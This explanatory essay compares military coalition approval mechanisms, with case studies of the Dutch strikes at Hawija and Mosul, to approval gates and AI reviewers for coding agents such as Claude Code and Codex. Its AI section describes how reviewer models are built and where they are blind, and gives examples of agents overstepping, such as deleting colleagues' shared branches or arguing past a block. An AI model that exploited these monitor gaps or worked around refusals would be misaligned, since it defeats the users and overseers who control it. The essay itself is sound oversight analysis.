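Goddard explains caveats as a compromise between two ways of running a coalition. In the first, all members follow common rules, each as strict as the strictest member requires. Everyone knows the rules, but a country might have to hold back its own forces because of another country's legal position, even when the other country has no part in the mission. In the second, each country follows its own view of the law, which leaves it free to act but makes its behaviour harder for a commander to predict. NATO combines the two by agreeing on a common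 plan and letting members declare where they will depart from it. Coalitions also often keep a chart of each country's position on questions that are likely to come up.

Formal caveats don't capture every difference between allies. Two countries can agree to attack members of an armed group but differ on how to identify them or how certain they must be. A commander may not discover this until a red card holder refuses an operation.

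A caveat, like the programmer's ban on deletions, works only if the overseer can tell which cases it covers. A pilot can obey a ban on flying outside a province without relying on the ally, because she can see where she is. A ban on strikes likely to kill more than two civilians depends on an estimate, which the ally may have produced. If the estimate is too low, the officer can approve a forbidden strike without seeing anything unusual.

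### Two keys

Under a dual key, an action can go ahead only if two parties both consent. The United Nations and NATO used this arrangement for air power over Bosnia. The UN had peacekeepers on the ground, and in June 1993 the Security Council allowed member states to use air power to support them around "safe areas", towns under UN protection. NATO, which had the aircraft, agreed that its first use of air power would need authorisation from the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, who later passed much of this authority to his civilian envoy, Yasushi Akashi.

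The UN and NATO disagreed more about the risks of bombing than about the facts. After NATO aircraft struck ammunition depots near Pale in May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces took hundreds of peacekeepers hostage. Every strike put UN personnel on the ground at risk, while NATO's pilots returned to their bases. In terms of the gate formula, the UN could lose far more than NATO from a wrong approval, so it had reason to refuse more often even when both had the same reports.

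Approval was also slow. In July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers in the safe area of Srebrenica asked for air support as Bosnian Serb forces advanced. NATO aircraft dropped bombs only on the afternoon of 11 July, the day the town fell, and the attackers afterwards murdered thousands of men and boys. Under the arrangement, aircraft could not bomb until approval came, which prevented mistaken bombing but also kept them from defending the town in time.

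Governments then changed who held the UN's key and agreed in advance on when both sides should use theirs. At a conference in London that month, they warned that an attack on Goražde, another safe area, would bring a substantial air response, and NATO later extended the warning to other towns. Boutros-Ghali gave the authority for air strikes to the UN's military commander in the region, General Bernard Janvier. When a mortar shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market on 28 August, Janvier was away, so General Rupert Smith gave the UN's consent in his place. NATO began bombing on 30 August.

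Britain and the United States built a dual-key system into the launch equipment for the 60 nuclear-armed American Thor missiles that Britain hosted between 1958 and 1963. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and Americans kept custody of the warheads. The two governments agreed to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

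In Bosnia, NATO's aircraft could have bombed without the UN's consent, and only the agreement to seek that consent prevented it. The Thor missile could not make a nuclear strike unless an officer from each government turned his key, so either side could refuse without relying on the other to respect its refusal. Each officer had to check that the order from his own government was genuine, which is much easier than judging whether the target was a good one.

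### Consent to the use of territory

A country can also refuse the use of its land or airspace. Britain and the United States have agreed since the early 1950s that they would decide jointly on American use of British bases in an emergency. When the United States planned to bomb Libya in April 1986, it asked Margaret Thatcher's government to let American bombers fly from England. Thatcher asked about the targets and the justification before she agreed. France refused to let the bombers cross its territory, so the raid went ahead by a route around France that added about 1,300 miles in each direction.

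France's refusal was a withholding veto, and it made the United States use more fuel and time. If Britain had refused, the Americans would have lost the use of these bombers but still had aircraft on carriers in the Mediterranean. The effect of a territorial refusal depends on what other routes and bases the operator has.

Goddard explains that a state may bear secondary responsibility for aiding an unlawful attack even if it only allowed its territory to be used. Thatcher's questions about the targets were therefore relevant to Britain's own legal position, although she had to rely largely on Washington for the answers.

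A nation has a stronger claim to approve or refuse operations on its own soil. NATO's targeting doctrine requires the host nation's consent to targeting activities there. A host that is a partner rather than a member may have to provide a list of critical infrastructure, a list of places that the force must not strike, and a maximum casualty estimate for each attack on its territory. A host representative may sit on the board that coordinates targets "when possible"; otherwise, the board must consider the host's views. A host without a representative on the board must rely on others to report its refusal accurately.

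Cyber teams need similar consent. US Cyber Command sends teams abroad on "hunt forward" missions, at a partner government's invitation, to look for intruders on that government's networks. The host decides which networks the team may enter and can end the team's access. It has a harder time confirming that the team reported everything it found and left nothing behind, because the team may have tools and knowledge of intruders that the host lacks. The host can reduce the risk by keeping its own logs and having its staff work beside the team.

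### Effects that a nation supplies without showing how

Several NATO members have offered to disrupt enemy computer systems for the alliance. They keep control of their cyber capabilities throughout, and they have reason to keep the details secret because a tool may stop working once its target learns how it works.

The commander of a large headquarters may want an enemy's air-defence radar to fail at a certain hour, for example, but the nation that has the tool can veto the operation by refusing to use it. If the nation accepts, the commander must rely on an operation whose workings he cannot see. NATO's targeting doctrine acknowledges that NATO staff may have limited insight into how nations develop and carry out such operations, and requires nations to provide at least the minimum information for a legal review.

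The minimum may not be enough to estimate harm. Engineers have measured the blast radius of a bomb, but malicious code can spread from the radar's network to a hospital that shares it. The targeting doctrine names this spread as the key risk and calls the methods for estimating it "nascent". It calls for advice from cyber staff who understand the tool well enough. If a nation has kept the tool to itself, the people who understand it best may all work for that nation.

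Satellites raise the same problem in a milder form. NATO owns none, and its air doctrine says that members provide satellite data voluntarily, under national laws and according to their own priorities. A commander might not receive the data he asked for. A member that doesn't want to help can put the request behind its own tasks without ever refusing it.

### Silence and withdrawal

The table compares these arrangements. Where no rule states what silence means, the entry gives the practical result.

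| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who approves | What the approver sees | Result of silence | How consent ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO target sets | NATO's supreme commander in Europe | All members | Categories of target | Agreement, under the silence procedure | A new decision by consensus |
| Red card | Coalition headquarters | The nation whose forces would take part | The target file, as far as the ally shares it | That nation does not strike | The holder refuses before the strike |
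| National caveat | Coalition headquarters | The nation has already refused | The class of mission | The restriction stays | The nation changes the caveat |
| Bosnia dual key | UN or NATO commanders | Both organisations | Reports from troops and aircraft | No bombing | Either organisation refuses |
| Thor dual key | Either government | Both governments | An order from its own government | No nuclear strike | Either officer withholds a key |
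| Use of bases or airspace | The nation that wants to use them | The nation that owns them | What the ally says about the operation | No permission | The owner closes the base or airspace |
| Visiting cyber team | Either government | The host | Its own networks and what the team reports | The team stays out | The host closes the team's access |
| Cyber effect for NATO | NATO's commander | The nation with the tool, and the commander | The commander sees the intended effect and minimum legal information | No effect | The nation stops, if it still can |

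Most of these arrangements require explicit approval before an operation can proceed. The silence procedure is the exception, since a proposal passes unless a member objects before the deadline. It suits proposals that members have already discussed better than those that reach a small delegation with little time to review them. A small government may stay silent because nobody had time to read the proposal, and other members can't distinguish that from agreement.

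Withdrawing consent works only while the operator still needs something from the overseer. Britain could have refused the use of its bases until the bombers took off for Libya, but afterwards it could only have refused to let them land. Neither government could have recalled a Thor missile in flight. A red card holder can withdraw approval until the bomb leaves the aircraft, provided she can reach the pilot. A nation that has released code into an enemy's network may lose control sooner, because copies of the code may be running on machines it cannot reach.

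## What happened when an approving nation could not check its ally's intelligence?

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed an ISIS car bomb factory in Hawija, a town in northern Iraq. The Dutch red card holders, who could refuse missions for their country's jets, had accepted the strike based on an estimate that it would kill no civilians. The strike set off explosives stored in the factory, and at least 70 civilians died.

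The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that its air force had carried out the strike. An independent inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), later reconstructed the decision from documents and interviews. Most people call it the Sorgdrager Commission, after its chair, former minister Winnie Sorgdrager.

The Netherlands joined the US-led coalition against ISIS in October 2014. It is not one of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which share intelligence closely. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), Five Eyes members of the coalition selected and researched targets, then passed them to other countries to bomb. Those countries might not see all the intelligence before or even after a strike.

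### How the target reached the Dutch officers

Work on the target began in December 2014. A US team at Langley, Virginia, concluded from four reports that the site was a car bomb factory and weapons store. The commission never learned the sources of those reports. US agencies scanned the site 13 times over the next few months and saw activity three times. The CIA, relying on four human sources, agreed that it was an ISIS site but noted "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood".

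The planners first proposed five 500-pound-class bombs. The estimated civilian harm was too high for the coalition, which allowed only strikes expected to kill no civilians, so the planners switched to one heavy bomb and five lighter, more precise ones. The new estimate was one civilian death by day (the site's guard) and none at night. The commission found no detailed record of how analysts had studied the daily movements of people in the area.

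Coalition officers discussed the target in Qatar on 28 and 29 May. Three Dutch officers could have attended the first meeting, but each later said someone else had gone. At the second meeting, the officers saw photographs of the site and read that analysts had detected home-made explosives there about six times, but the papers gave no quantities. The entry under legal and political concerns was "None identified at this time", and the only nearby buildings listed as a concern were warehouses. Three hours after this meeting, a US board in Kuwait approved the target. When the commission asked the Dutch officers about this board, they did not recognise it.

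The formal request reached the Dutch red card holders in Qatar on 31 May, two days before the strike. Only the Netherlands and the United States had the lighter bombs, and Dutch officers thought the Americans needed theirs in Syria. The commander of the Dutch detachment, who was in Jordan, left the assessment to a red card holder in Qatar. He told the commission that if the Americans considered a target good enough, the Netherlands would carry out the strike.

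The red card holders did use their right to refuse. The draft plan set the attack for 21:00, and one of them objected that people would be outdoors then, enjoying the cooler air. The other remembered a mosque in the area and expected worshippers to walk home through the industrial zone. They told the American planner that the Netherlands would not fly at that hour. The planner resisted at first because he would have to rearrange other things, such as a tanker aircraft, but he moved the strike to 23:58.

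### The staff the Netherlands did not send

The officers in Qatar had no Dutch intelligence on the target, no Dutch intelligence officer to question the American material, and no military lawyer. In an addendum to its report, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) noted that the United States had told the Netherlands which staff the headquarters needed. According to Just Security, the Dutch military had written doctrine on the intelligence problem in late 2014 but changed nothing in practice.

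The cabinet accepted much of this in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2025), a letter to parliament dated 14 March. It said the government had wanted to join the coalition quickly and had started before filling every post it considered important. As a result, the Netherlands could judge only in the last phases of the process whether others had followed the right procedures, a much weaker check than judging whether their conclusions were right.

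Who held the red card is still disputed. According to NL Times, the State's lawyers told a court that the detachment commander in Jordan, who also led the unit that bombed Hawija, held it and that a legal adviser had advised him. This partly fits the commission's account, in which the officers in Qatar acted under a mandate and the commander left the decision to one of them. But the commission rejected the claim, which ministers had repeated to parliament, that a legal adviser took part in the decision.

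### The explosion

The coalition and the Netherlands knew that the factory held explosives and might blow up. The Dutch Ministry of Defence wrote that the explosion was far larger than the available intelligence had suggested, and larger than the coalition's American commander had estimated from experience. Its effects reached well beyond the target into the surrounding neighbourhood. The commission counted at least 70 civilian deaths. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that interviewed survivors, reports at least 85 in its response, *Committee Sorgdrager*.

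The Intercept (2022) published US emails written after the strike, in which an official defended the estimate of no civilian deaths at night as accurate because the method "does not account for secondary explosions". So an officer who repeated every step of the calculation would have reached the same answer. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, obtained declassified papers showing that the Dutch red card holder knew before the strike that the damage could exceed the estimate.

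### Lack of access, and knowledge nobody used

The commission's main conclusion was that the intelligence services had failed to notice the large quantity of explosives. It also concluded that the Netherlands had relied entirely on American intelligence and neglected to build its own position. Better access to American files would not have corrected all of these failures.

| What the officers needed to know | Who knew it before the strike | Could the Dutch have found out? |
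|---|---|---|
| How much explosive the factory held | Apparently nobody in the coalition | No |
| That it might blow up | The Americans and the Dutch | They already knew |
| That the CIA had warned about homes nearby | US agencies | Only if the Americans shared it |
| How long analysts had watched the area | US analysts | Perhaps, by asking |
| That people lived in the industrial zone | People familiar with Hawija, and aid agencies | Yes |

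The last row is the clearest example of information the Dutch could have used. In Iraqi towns like Hawija, people live and work in industrial zones. The International Organization for Migration had recorded people fleeing to Hawija, and many of them could not leave once ISIS took the town. A local businessman told the commission he had let displaced people use one of his buildings in the zone. The commission concluded that a well-prepared detachment should have known the zone was inhabited. But one of the red card holders remembered it as an industrial area with no residential neighbourhood within a few hundred metres.

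This also weakens the one precaution the officers took, which was to move the strike to midnight. The commission called the move careful, and it made sense if the people at risk were passers-by, but it would not protect people sleeping in the buildings. According to the businessman, displaced people guarded the premises at night and did odd jobs by day. The American estimate of one guard by day and nobody at night may have missed them too.

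### Whether better information would have led to a refusal

Some evidence suggests that it would have. The officers had already refused one version of the plan because people might be outdoors, so they would probably have taken reports of families sleeping next to the target seriously. Airwars also says that at least one other ally refused to carry out the strike on the available intelligence, but the commission's findings do not depend on this claim.

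Even a Dutch analyst with full access to the American files would apparently not have found out how much explosive the factory held, which would have given an officer the strongest reason to refuse. The approving officer should therefore be compared with one who had a lawyer, an intelligence officer, the CIA's remark and some knowledge of the town. The commission found that better staffing would have allowed a more careful judgement of the intelligence and the choice of weapons. The cabinet pointed out that the commission did not conclude that the outcome would have been different.

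A better-informed Dutch officer might still have approved the strike, particularly if his rules required him to look at the official estimate. The American commander approved it even though the US agencies knew about the neighbourhood, and the commission concluded that he knowingly took a risk because he gave great weight to stopping the car bombs.

He would have had to apply those rules differently. If he had put the chance of an explosion that killed 70 people at only 2%, the expected toll would have been 1.4 deaths, above the coalition's limit of zero. But by that reasoning the coalition could hardly have bombed any explosives factory near homes, and ISIS's car bombs often killed many civilians. The expected gain at Hawija was modest, since the US board judged that destroying the factory would "moderately degrade" ISIS's ability to build car bombs for the fighting nearby. An officer who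 knew all this could reasonably have refused, but he would have needed the confidence to overrule an estimate that his own mandate accepted.

His refusal might not have saved anyone, since the Americans had the same lighter bombs and their commander wanted the strike "at the earliest possible time". If another ally did refuse before the Dutch agreed, its refusal did not stop the strike.

### What parliament could check

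The Dutch parliament depended on the ministry for information much as the red card holders depended on the Americans. In 2018 and 2019, ministers told it that no civilians had been in the immediate area of the target. They also described a series of safeguards, the last of which was a pilot who could look at the surroundings and call off the attack. The commission found that this last safeguard applied to missions in support of troops on the ground. In a planned strike like Hawija, which took place at night, the pilots release their bombs from a great distance and have to trust the process that came before.

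The official record of the strike also left out the suspected civilian deaths. The detachment commander phoned the ministry within hours to warn that civilians might have died, but did not record this suspicion on the form that prosecutors use to decide whether to investigate. The Sorgdrager Commission criticised him for this. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026) reports that a separate inquiry later cleared him. The inquiry found that Dutch commanders had consistently recorded only what they could establish as fact, and that just one of more than 500 forms mentioned suspected civilian deaths. A government cannot tell from such records how often the strikes it approves go wrong.

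The commission had asked for years for video that a Dutch F-16 filmed over Hawija the next morning. The ministry replied that the footage had been judged irrelevant and overwritten. In March 2025, two months after the commission reported and days after the newspaper *de Volkskrant* questioned that account, the minister announced that the video had turned up at Leeuwarden air base. It showed destruction in the industrial zone and the neighbouring residential areas. The commission reopened its investigation and found that on 9 June 2015 the defence minister of the time had been shown a compilation that included clips from the video. It concluded that everyone present should have realised that civilians had almost certainly died, and that the ministry had obstructed parliament's oversight. A second commission found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the video. It blamed misunderstandings,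 staff changes and poor organisation, and judged that the video had added little for the military at the time because American drone images were better.

### Mosul, 2016

Another Dutch strike apparently relied on outdated intelligence. On 22 March 2016, Dutch aircraft bombed a building at the University of Mosul that US intelligence had identified as temporary housing for ISIS members and their families, but the ISIS members had apparently left. A Dutch inquiry found that two families were moving out to escape the bombing and that the strike killed seven civilians, including a child, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*.

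The Americans had last updated the intelligence seven weeks before the strike, which was within the coalition's maximum age, a figure that remains secret. If a red card holder had asked whether the planners had followed the rules, the truthful answer would have been yes. Asking how old the intelligence was would have been more useful, and that question could have been answered without revealing any source.

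The Netherlands had begun to improve its staffing before the Mosul strike. The ministry placed a legal adviser at the headquarters in Qatar from July 2015, and intelligence officers followed. A lawyer can assess whether a strike on an ISIS residence would be lawful, but can't tell from the target file that the residents have changed.

The Netherlands also learned about the deaths late. Airwars reported possible civilian harm to the US military in 2017, but US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, dismissed the claim as "non-credible" for lack of information. Because of that label, nobody told the Dutch about the claim, and they learned of it from the press in 2023. Dutch investigators then visited the site and interviewed witnesses and survivors, and the ministry acknowledged the seven deaths in March 2026. According to Just Security, Central Command still calls the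 claim non-credible.

Neither military had looked beyond aerial footage after the strike. Just Security cites an internal US review of 21 cases in which investigators on the ground found civilian casualties. Aerial footage had missed those casualties in 19 of the cases.

### The reforms

The ministry's main change is that a "national approval authority" team, with at least legal and intelligence expertise, must approve each strike in future missions of this kind. The Dutch had already used this arrangement in 2018. The ministry describes the old red card as only a power to stop a strike. Requiring approval instead would have made little difference at Hawija, where the officers received a request and accepted it.

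The ministry also wants to place the team where the relevant information arrives, if partners allow it. Specialists in the Netherlands are to help it judge foreign intelligence, and the government is investing in drones and satellites. These measures would make it easier to notice that a zone is inhabited or that a file is old, but they would not necessarily have revealed the explosives at Hawija.

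The cabinet has also promised to tell parliament, before a mission, what intelligence the Dutch will have. If they cannot fill the right posts, use their own intelligence or see enough of a partner's, the government must assess the risk and report it. Parliament can then decide whether to accept that risk, which it could not properly do in 2014, though this doesn't make any particular strike easier to check.

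The Dutch Ministry of Defence wrote that some dependence on allies would remain despite these reforms, because a country like the Netherlands can never gather as much intelligence as the Five Eyes and every country keeps its sources and methods secret. An intelligence officer who sees only a partner's conclusions can question them and look for contradictions, but may still be unable to test them. The Netherlands could refuse all strikes it cannot verify, but in a coalition like this one, that might mean refusing most strikes.

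The ministry is therefore seeking a letter of intent with countries it often fights beside, setting out what they should agree on before a mission. It has proposed topics such as intelligence sharing, information about civilians in the area, and reports of casualties. Partners still have to agree, and Just Security reports that the United States has since removed many of the teams that worked to reduce civilian harm. *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026) recommended that partners tell the Netherlands "directly and without exception" about any report of possible civilian deaths from a Dutch strike. This would include reports the partner does not believe, like the one on Mosul.

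## How are approval gates for AI agents built?

Coalition planners had shaped the request that the Dutch officers at Hawija received, including its timing and the facts it left out. An approval gate for an AI agent is software, so its builders make such choices in advance for every request.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a good example because Anthropic documents its rules in detail. It runs in a programmer's terminal or editor, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of incidents, in which a programmer tells the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and a team keeps shared branches on a server and private ones on its members' computers. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those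 whose names fit a pattern, and proposes a command to delete them, though the programmer may have meant only the branches on her own computer.

The gate must determine whether to hold the command for review, show any held command to a reviewer, and act on the answer or the lack of one. If the reviewer refuses, the agent needs something else to do. Afterwards, someone may want to know what happened.

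### Which actions stop

Anthropic's documentation, *Permission modes*, describes Claude Code's modes as of November 2026. In manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most edits, commands and network connections. Because it stops so often, the programmer misses few of its actions but is interrupted frequently. In a post about its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI objects that a programmer's agents can't halt every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch google.com.

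*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes two common alternatives to asking for approval before an action. The agent can act and then show the result before anyone commits to it, or it can run freely until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Reviewing afterwards suits file edits, because the programmer can restore the old version, but not messages already sent to customers. Waiting for a risk signal cuts approval requests the most, but its safety depends on how well the signal detects risk.

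Most guidance sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo that harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report on AI agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus research agenda, write that people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also describe the Singapore government's framework for agents, which calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything that crosses a limit the user has set.

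In the gate formula, these criteria are ways to estimate H, the harm a refusal avoids, without judging the particular proposal. Deleting shared branches scores badly on all of them because it could destroy work that has no other copy, and that work may belong to colleagues who have no say in the approval.

Claude Code's auto mode checks each action against three tiers in order, and the first tier that covers the action determines how it is handled. The first tier consists of rules that the programmer or her employer has written to allow, forbid or always ask about certain actions, along with a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, such as file search. The second tier lets the agent edit files inside the project without asking, because the programmer can inspect and undo those edits with version control. Everything else, including most commands and network requests, goes to the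 third tier, where a separate AI model approves or blocks the action in place of a person.

An "allow" rule isn't enough to approve some actions. For example, it can't approve a command that the software recognises as deleting the programmer's home folder, and changes to the agent's own settings still go to the AI reviewer.

By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026 the agent can by default read files, and can edit them and run commands in its working folder, but it has no network access. It asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Nobody has to judge the commands that stay within them, because they can damage little except the working folder. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability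 and many tasks need the network.

The table shows how these designs treat five actions.

| Action | Claude Code, manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a file in the project | Asks the programmer | Runs | Runs |
| Fetch an unfamiliar web page | Asks the programmer | AI reviewer decides | Asks the programmer |
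| Delete branches on the shared server | Asks the programmer | AI reviewer decides | Asks the programmer |
| Delete the home folder | Asks the programmer | Asks, and refuses after two minutes without an answer | Asks the programmer |

### A whole plan or each step

The programmer could also stop the agent once, before it changes anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the code until she approves. She can rewrite the plan or send it back with comments. When she approves it, she can hand the work to auto mode or check each edit herself.

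Misunderstandings are easiest to catch in a plan. If the plan says "delete all branches on the server that are more than a year old", the programmer can see from that one line that the agent has interpreted her request too broadly. She also has to concentrate only once, and users seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

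Many of the rejected plans may have been harmless drafts that the user wanted to adjust, since people often improve a plan by sending it back with comments. Most single commands are routine, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The figures therefore don't show that people are 13 times better at spotting danger in plans.

But reviewing a plan can't catch a mistake in a later command, such as a search pattern that matches the wrong branches. Step approval is worthwhile for the few irreversible actions in a plan, and the plan can help identify them in advance.

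The gate can also come at the end of the agent's work. Software teams commonly require someone to approve a "pull request", a proposed set of changes, before merging it into the main version of the code. The programmer can let the agent make hundreds of edits, then review the finished change alongside its test results. This works because the edits don't affect users until she accepts them. By default, Claude Code's AI reviewer blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved.

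The final approval can also come from an AI. In September 2026, GitHub, which hosts code for many software teams, began letting its AI reviewer, Copilot, give approvals that count towards a team's approval requirement. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is off unless the team turns it on.

### What the request shows, and who writes it

Suppose the deletion command reaches the programmer. The request might read "Remove stale branches to tidy the repository", which is accurate but leaves out almost everything she needs to know. Like the two-line summary on the red card holder's screen, it comes from the party that knows more.

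Bengio and colleagues describe one proposed standard, the "Minimal Explanation Packet", which bundles a summary of the plan with a trace of what went into and came out of each tool and an indication of whether the action complies with policy. A useful request for the branch deletion would separate what software can establish from what only the agent can supply:

| Part of the request | Branch example | Possible source |
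|---|---|---|
| The exact action | A command that deletes every server branch whose name starts with "old" | The command itself |
| Its effect | 14 branches, 9 of them made by colleagues | A program that lists the matches and deletes nothing |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Five branches have no other copy | The same program |
| The authority for it | "Clean up old branches" | The programmer's own message |
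| The reason for it | "These branches look abandoned" | The agent |

Only the last row relies on the agent's own account. If the request shows only that account, the programmer has to accept it or investigate for herself. If it shows only the exact command, the information is accurate, but she may not understand it. The rows in between take more engineering because someone has to write a program that works out the effect of each kind of action.

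Claude Code does a small version of this. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, the software itself checks whether any such work exists and passes the result to the AI reviewer, so the reviewer doesn't rely on the agent's description.

The request can also offer more than yes or no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the overseer approve, edit or reject an action, Bengio and colleagues report. Editing would let the programmer remove the nine branches that belong to colleagues and approve the remaining five. If she could only approve or reject the request, she would have to reject it and wait for the agent to guess what she would accept. Amazon's system for building agents has an option for cases where the person must add information before the action goes ahead.

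### When another model answers

Claude Code's AI reviewer is a classifier that sorts each action into "allow" or "block". At its launch, it worked in two passes. The first gave a quick one-word answer and had instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flagged the action, the second looked at the same material again and reasoned in writing before deciding. This saves time and money because most actions clear the first pass. The second pass can allow a harmless action that the first flagged, but it can't catch a harmful one that the first let through.

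The reviewer receives the programmer's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, such as the contents of a web page. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could mislead the reviewer, for example by claiming that an action is safe because the user approved it earlier. It wants the reviewer to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". It removes the tool results because hostile instructions from outside usually enter through them, and they can't directly manipulate a reviewer that never receives them. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

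In Anthropic's tests, also showing the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted. When the reviewer saw only the actions, without the user's messages, it let the fewest harmful actions through but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Anthropic chose this design knowing that it loses some evidence. If the programmer says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

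The reviewer mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. It compares the action with a list of things to block, considers exceptions, and then looks for the user's consent. Under its strict instructions, anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch from the server, and "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

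OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, *Auto-review*, handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person for approval. The reviewer is another Codex agent, and it receives more information: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool results, and the exact request. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run checks that change nothing, though it rarely does. Because it sees tool results, it might notice from the branch list that nine branches belong to other people. It also reads text that the agent wrote or fetched from outside, which Anthropic's design avoids.

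Codex's reviewer sorts requests by risk. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk ones also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk ones. Claude Code similarly has a category called "hard denies", which its reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. These include sending private code or passwords to an outside service. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

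An agent may also delegate part of its task to another agent, which makes it harder to trace what the programmer authorized. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so a task the programmer never mentioned can look like a direct order. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, each action as that agent works, and its conduct and report when it finishes. If the last check finds a problem, the first agent still gets the report, with a warning attached.

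Bengio and colleagues ask whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents to keep oversight coherent along the whole chain. They also cite Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services, guidance from several cybersecurity agencies that describes unexpected behaviour among interacting agents, and failures that spread from one agent to the next, as a key challenge for wider use. A gate that checks one action at a time is poorly suited to catching either.

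A programmer who hands approval to a model no longer judges each command, but she has to decide whether to trust the model, which she also can't fully check. Bengio and colleagues raise this concern about AI developers, who increasingly use AI to oversee AI and may struggle to verify the system of oversight. The programmer can at least read the rules, because Claude Code can print its default lists and OpenAI publishes Codex's policy.

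But Anthropic has changed both the reviewer's rules and the model behind it since launching auto mode, so a programmer who studied the reviewer in its first month would need to study it again. At launch, the default rules blocked the agent from sending changes straight to the main branch of a project. The current rules allow it and rely on any protection that the project's server applies. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Claude Sonnet 5.

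### Refusal and silence

When someone in a coalition refuses an action, planners look for another aircraft or target. An agent can look for another way within seconds, so designers have to say what kind of alternative is acceptable. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. In the branch example, the agent could show the programmer the list and ask which branches to delete. Codex gives similar instructions, including one to stop and ask the user if no safer alternative exists.

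If the agent can try again after a refusal, a mistaken refusal usually means only one more attempt. In Anthropic's tests on its own employees' work, the reviewer wrongly blocked about one harmless action in 250, so a long task would rarely finish if each block ended the session.

Claude Code counts the actions its AI reviewer blocks, because an agent that keeps proposing refused actions may have gone wrong. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops relying on the reviewer and asks the programmer. If the reviewer made random errors at the rate Anthropic measured, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect twenty wrong blocks, and three in a row would almost never happen. Reaching either limit therefore probably has a systematic cause. The agent may keep trying to do something the user wouldn't want, or the reviewer may lack context, such as the fact that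 a server belongs to the programmer's own company. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks context.

The programmer then has to decide on a request that the automated reviewer has just refused, perhaps an hour after she last looked at the session. If she approves it, auto mode resumes. Seeing all three blocked actions together would help her, since she may learn more from the pattern than from the latest action. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions that she can open.

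Codex also stops after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews, by interrupting the agent's current turn. The second limit counts only recent reviews, so scattered refusals in a very long task don't add up to a stop, though they could in Claude Code.

An agent may run when nobody is available to approve its actions, such as overnight. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run once it reached the limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue with the rest. This saves the night's work, but a misbehaving agent no longer has to stop at that point.

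Silence usually counts as refusal in these systems, unlike in NATO's silence procedure. In manual mode, an ordinary request waits until the programmer answers, even if she is away for a day, which is safe but wasteful. For commands that would delete something critical, auto mode shows a two-minute countdown and then refuses, so the agent can get on with other work. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three such requests expire unanswered, the software refuses further ones immediately until she sends a new message.

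The same rule applies when the AI reviewer fails to give a verdict. Claude Code denies the action. Codex doesn't run it either, but it tells the agent that a timeout isn't proof that the action is unsafe. It may be worth the agent proposing the action again, since nobody has judged it.

Treating silence as approval would suit only cases where delay does more harm than a mistaken action. The Srebrenica example shows that such cases exist, but they are rare for coding agents, since a deletion can nearly always wait for a reply.

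### How long an approval lasts

An approval can cover one action, every similar action in a session, or every similar action from then on. Broader approvals mean fewer requests, but a rule that allows any command starting with a common programming language's name allows almost anything, since a program in that language can do whatever the programmer's computer can. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own users had such a rule. Claude Code suspends these broad rules while auto mode is on and restores them when the programmer leaves that mode.

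When the programmer tells Claude Code in conversation that a blocked action is allowed, her approval counts only if she names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can delete branches" would not be enough, but naming the branches could be. The approval covers that action once unless she says it is a standing approval. When a user overrides a refusal in Codex, the approval also applies to only one retry of exactly that action. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

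An approval should also lapse if the proposal changes after the overseer has looked at it. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval of a pull request when someone adds changes, just as it cancels a person's approval. Otherwise, an author could get approval for one version and merge another, even by accident.

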